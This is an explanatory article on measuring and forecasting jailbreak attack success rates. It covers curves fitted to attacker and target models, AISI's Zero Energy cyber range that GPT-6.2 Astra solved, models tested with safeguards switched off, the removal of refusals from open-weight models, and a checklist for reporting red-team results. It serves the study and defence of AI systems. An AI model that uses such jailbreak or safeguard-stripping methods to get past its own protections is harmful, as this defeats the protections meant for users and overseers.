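Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, and checked it against results for closed models from Google and OpenAI that they had left out of the fit. The curve matched those results closely, but every closed model scored higher than every attacker, so the check covered only weak attackers against strong targets. Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3, were much harder to break than the formula predicts, probably because their developers had trained them to refuse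 more readily or to resist attacks. The researchers left all four out of the median curve, so the forecast doesn't apply to models with unusually heavy safety training.

The forecast for human testers is less certain than the formula. It relies on a multiple-choice score to measure persuasion and cunning, and small differences near the top of the scale have a large effect. A rise from 95% to 99% widens the gap slightly more than a rise from 80% to 95%. People also reuse tricks from one request to the next, which the four attack methods don't do. Panfilov and colleagues compared the four and found that a better method shifts the whole curve.

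The groups of agents that Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2026 fit the trend for attacking models. But the groups broke every target, so a lower predicted attack success rate doesn't mean that a determined attacker will fail.

Experts can also misjudge the pace of change. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, though with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

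### Do informed tests exaggerate the danger?

A test that gives the attacker every advantage can overstate what attackers can do today. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several such advantages in AISI's Zero Energy simulation. The models ran without safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A router fault also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

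The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. It also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. The test could therefore overstate the danger to a closely monitored network and understate it for a neglected one.

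Testers can deal with much of this by changing one advantage at a time. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two success rates will show how much starting inside helps. Running the same attacks with the safeguards on and off would show how much the safeguards help.

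A red team cannot try a method that nobody has invented, however much access or money it has. In February 2026, AISI announced a new automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. A team that had tested the same systems a year earlier could not have used it. Access can still help testers find underlying flaws, and removing a flaw also stops future methods that would have relied on it. Latent-space attacks have a similar advantage, because testers can use them to search for dangerous internal states without knowing which words would produce those states. Neither approach guarantees that testers will find every flaw.

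Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every attacker has white-box access. AISI points out that people can also remove the safeguards and run copies that no one can monitor. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models just to prepare for their experiment. A low black-box ASR is therefore weak evidence that an open model resists misuse by someone who downloads it, and the relevant test includes fine-tuning. Attackers still may not know everything about a product built on the model, because the company running it can keep its filters and other code private.

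Testing closed models with their safeguards off also gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. AISI found that two leading open models of 2026 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If it stays that short, attackers will have open models with similar abilities to the tested ones in less than a year.

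### What a report should state

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For an ASR, a reader needs at least the following:

- The exact version of the target, and which safeguards were on, off or altered.
- What the attackers knew at the start, including any source code, weights, documents or published exploits.
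- What feedback they received, such as verdicts, scores or the target's reasoning.
- Who or what attacked, and whether the testers had removed an attacking model's refusals.
- The budget in attempts, time and computation, and whether the ASR counts single attempts or goals achieved in any of several attempts.
- Whether the attackers adapted to this defence or reused a static attack set.
- What counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction.
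- The number of attempts behind the percentage, with any failed or excluded runs.
- For a verifier, the benign pass rate, and for other safeguards, the cost to ordinary users.
- Which tests, judges or attacking models the builders had held out, and how information about them might have leaked.
- Any access the attackers had by mistake.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished on Zero Energy, but an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%. The unintended network access matters more, because without it the models would have had to break into the outer machines first, and the test doesn't show how often they would have succeeded.

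For a forecast, the report should also give the fitted formula, the range of the data behind it, how far the forecast extends beyond that range, and how well the formula predicted results left out of the fit. The report should also give the date of the test and the conditions that would make a new one necessary. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, because every attacker can then use it.
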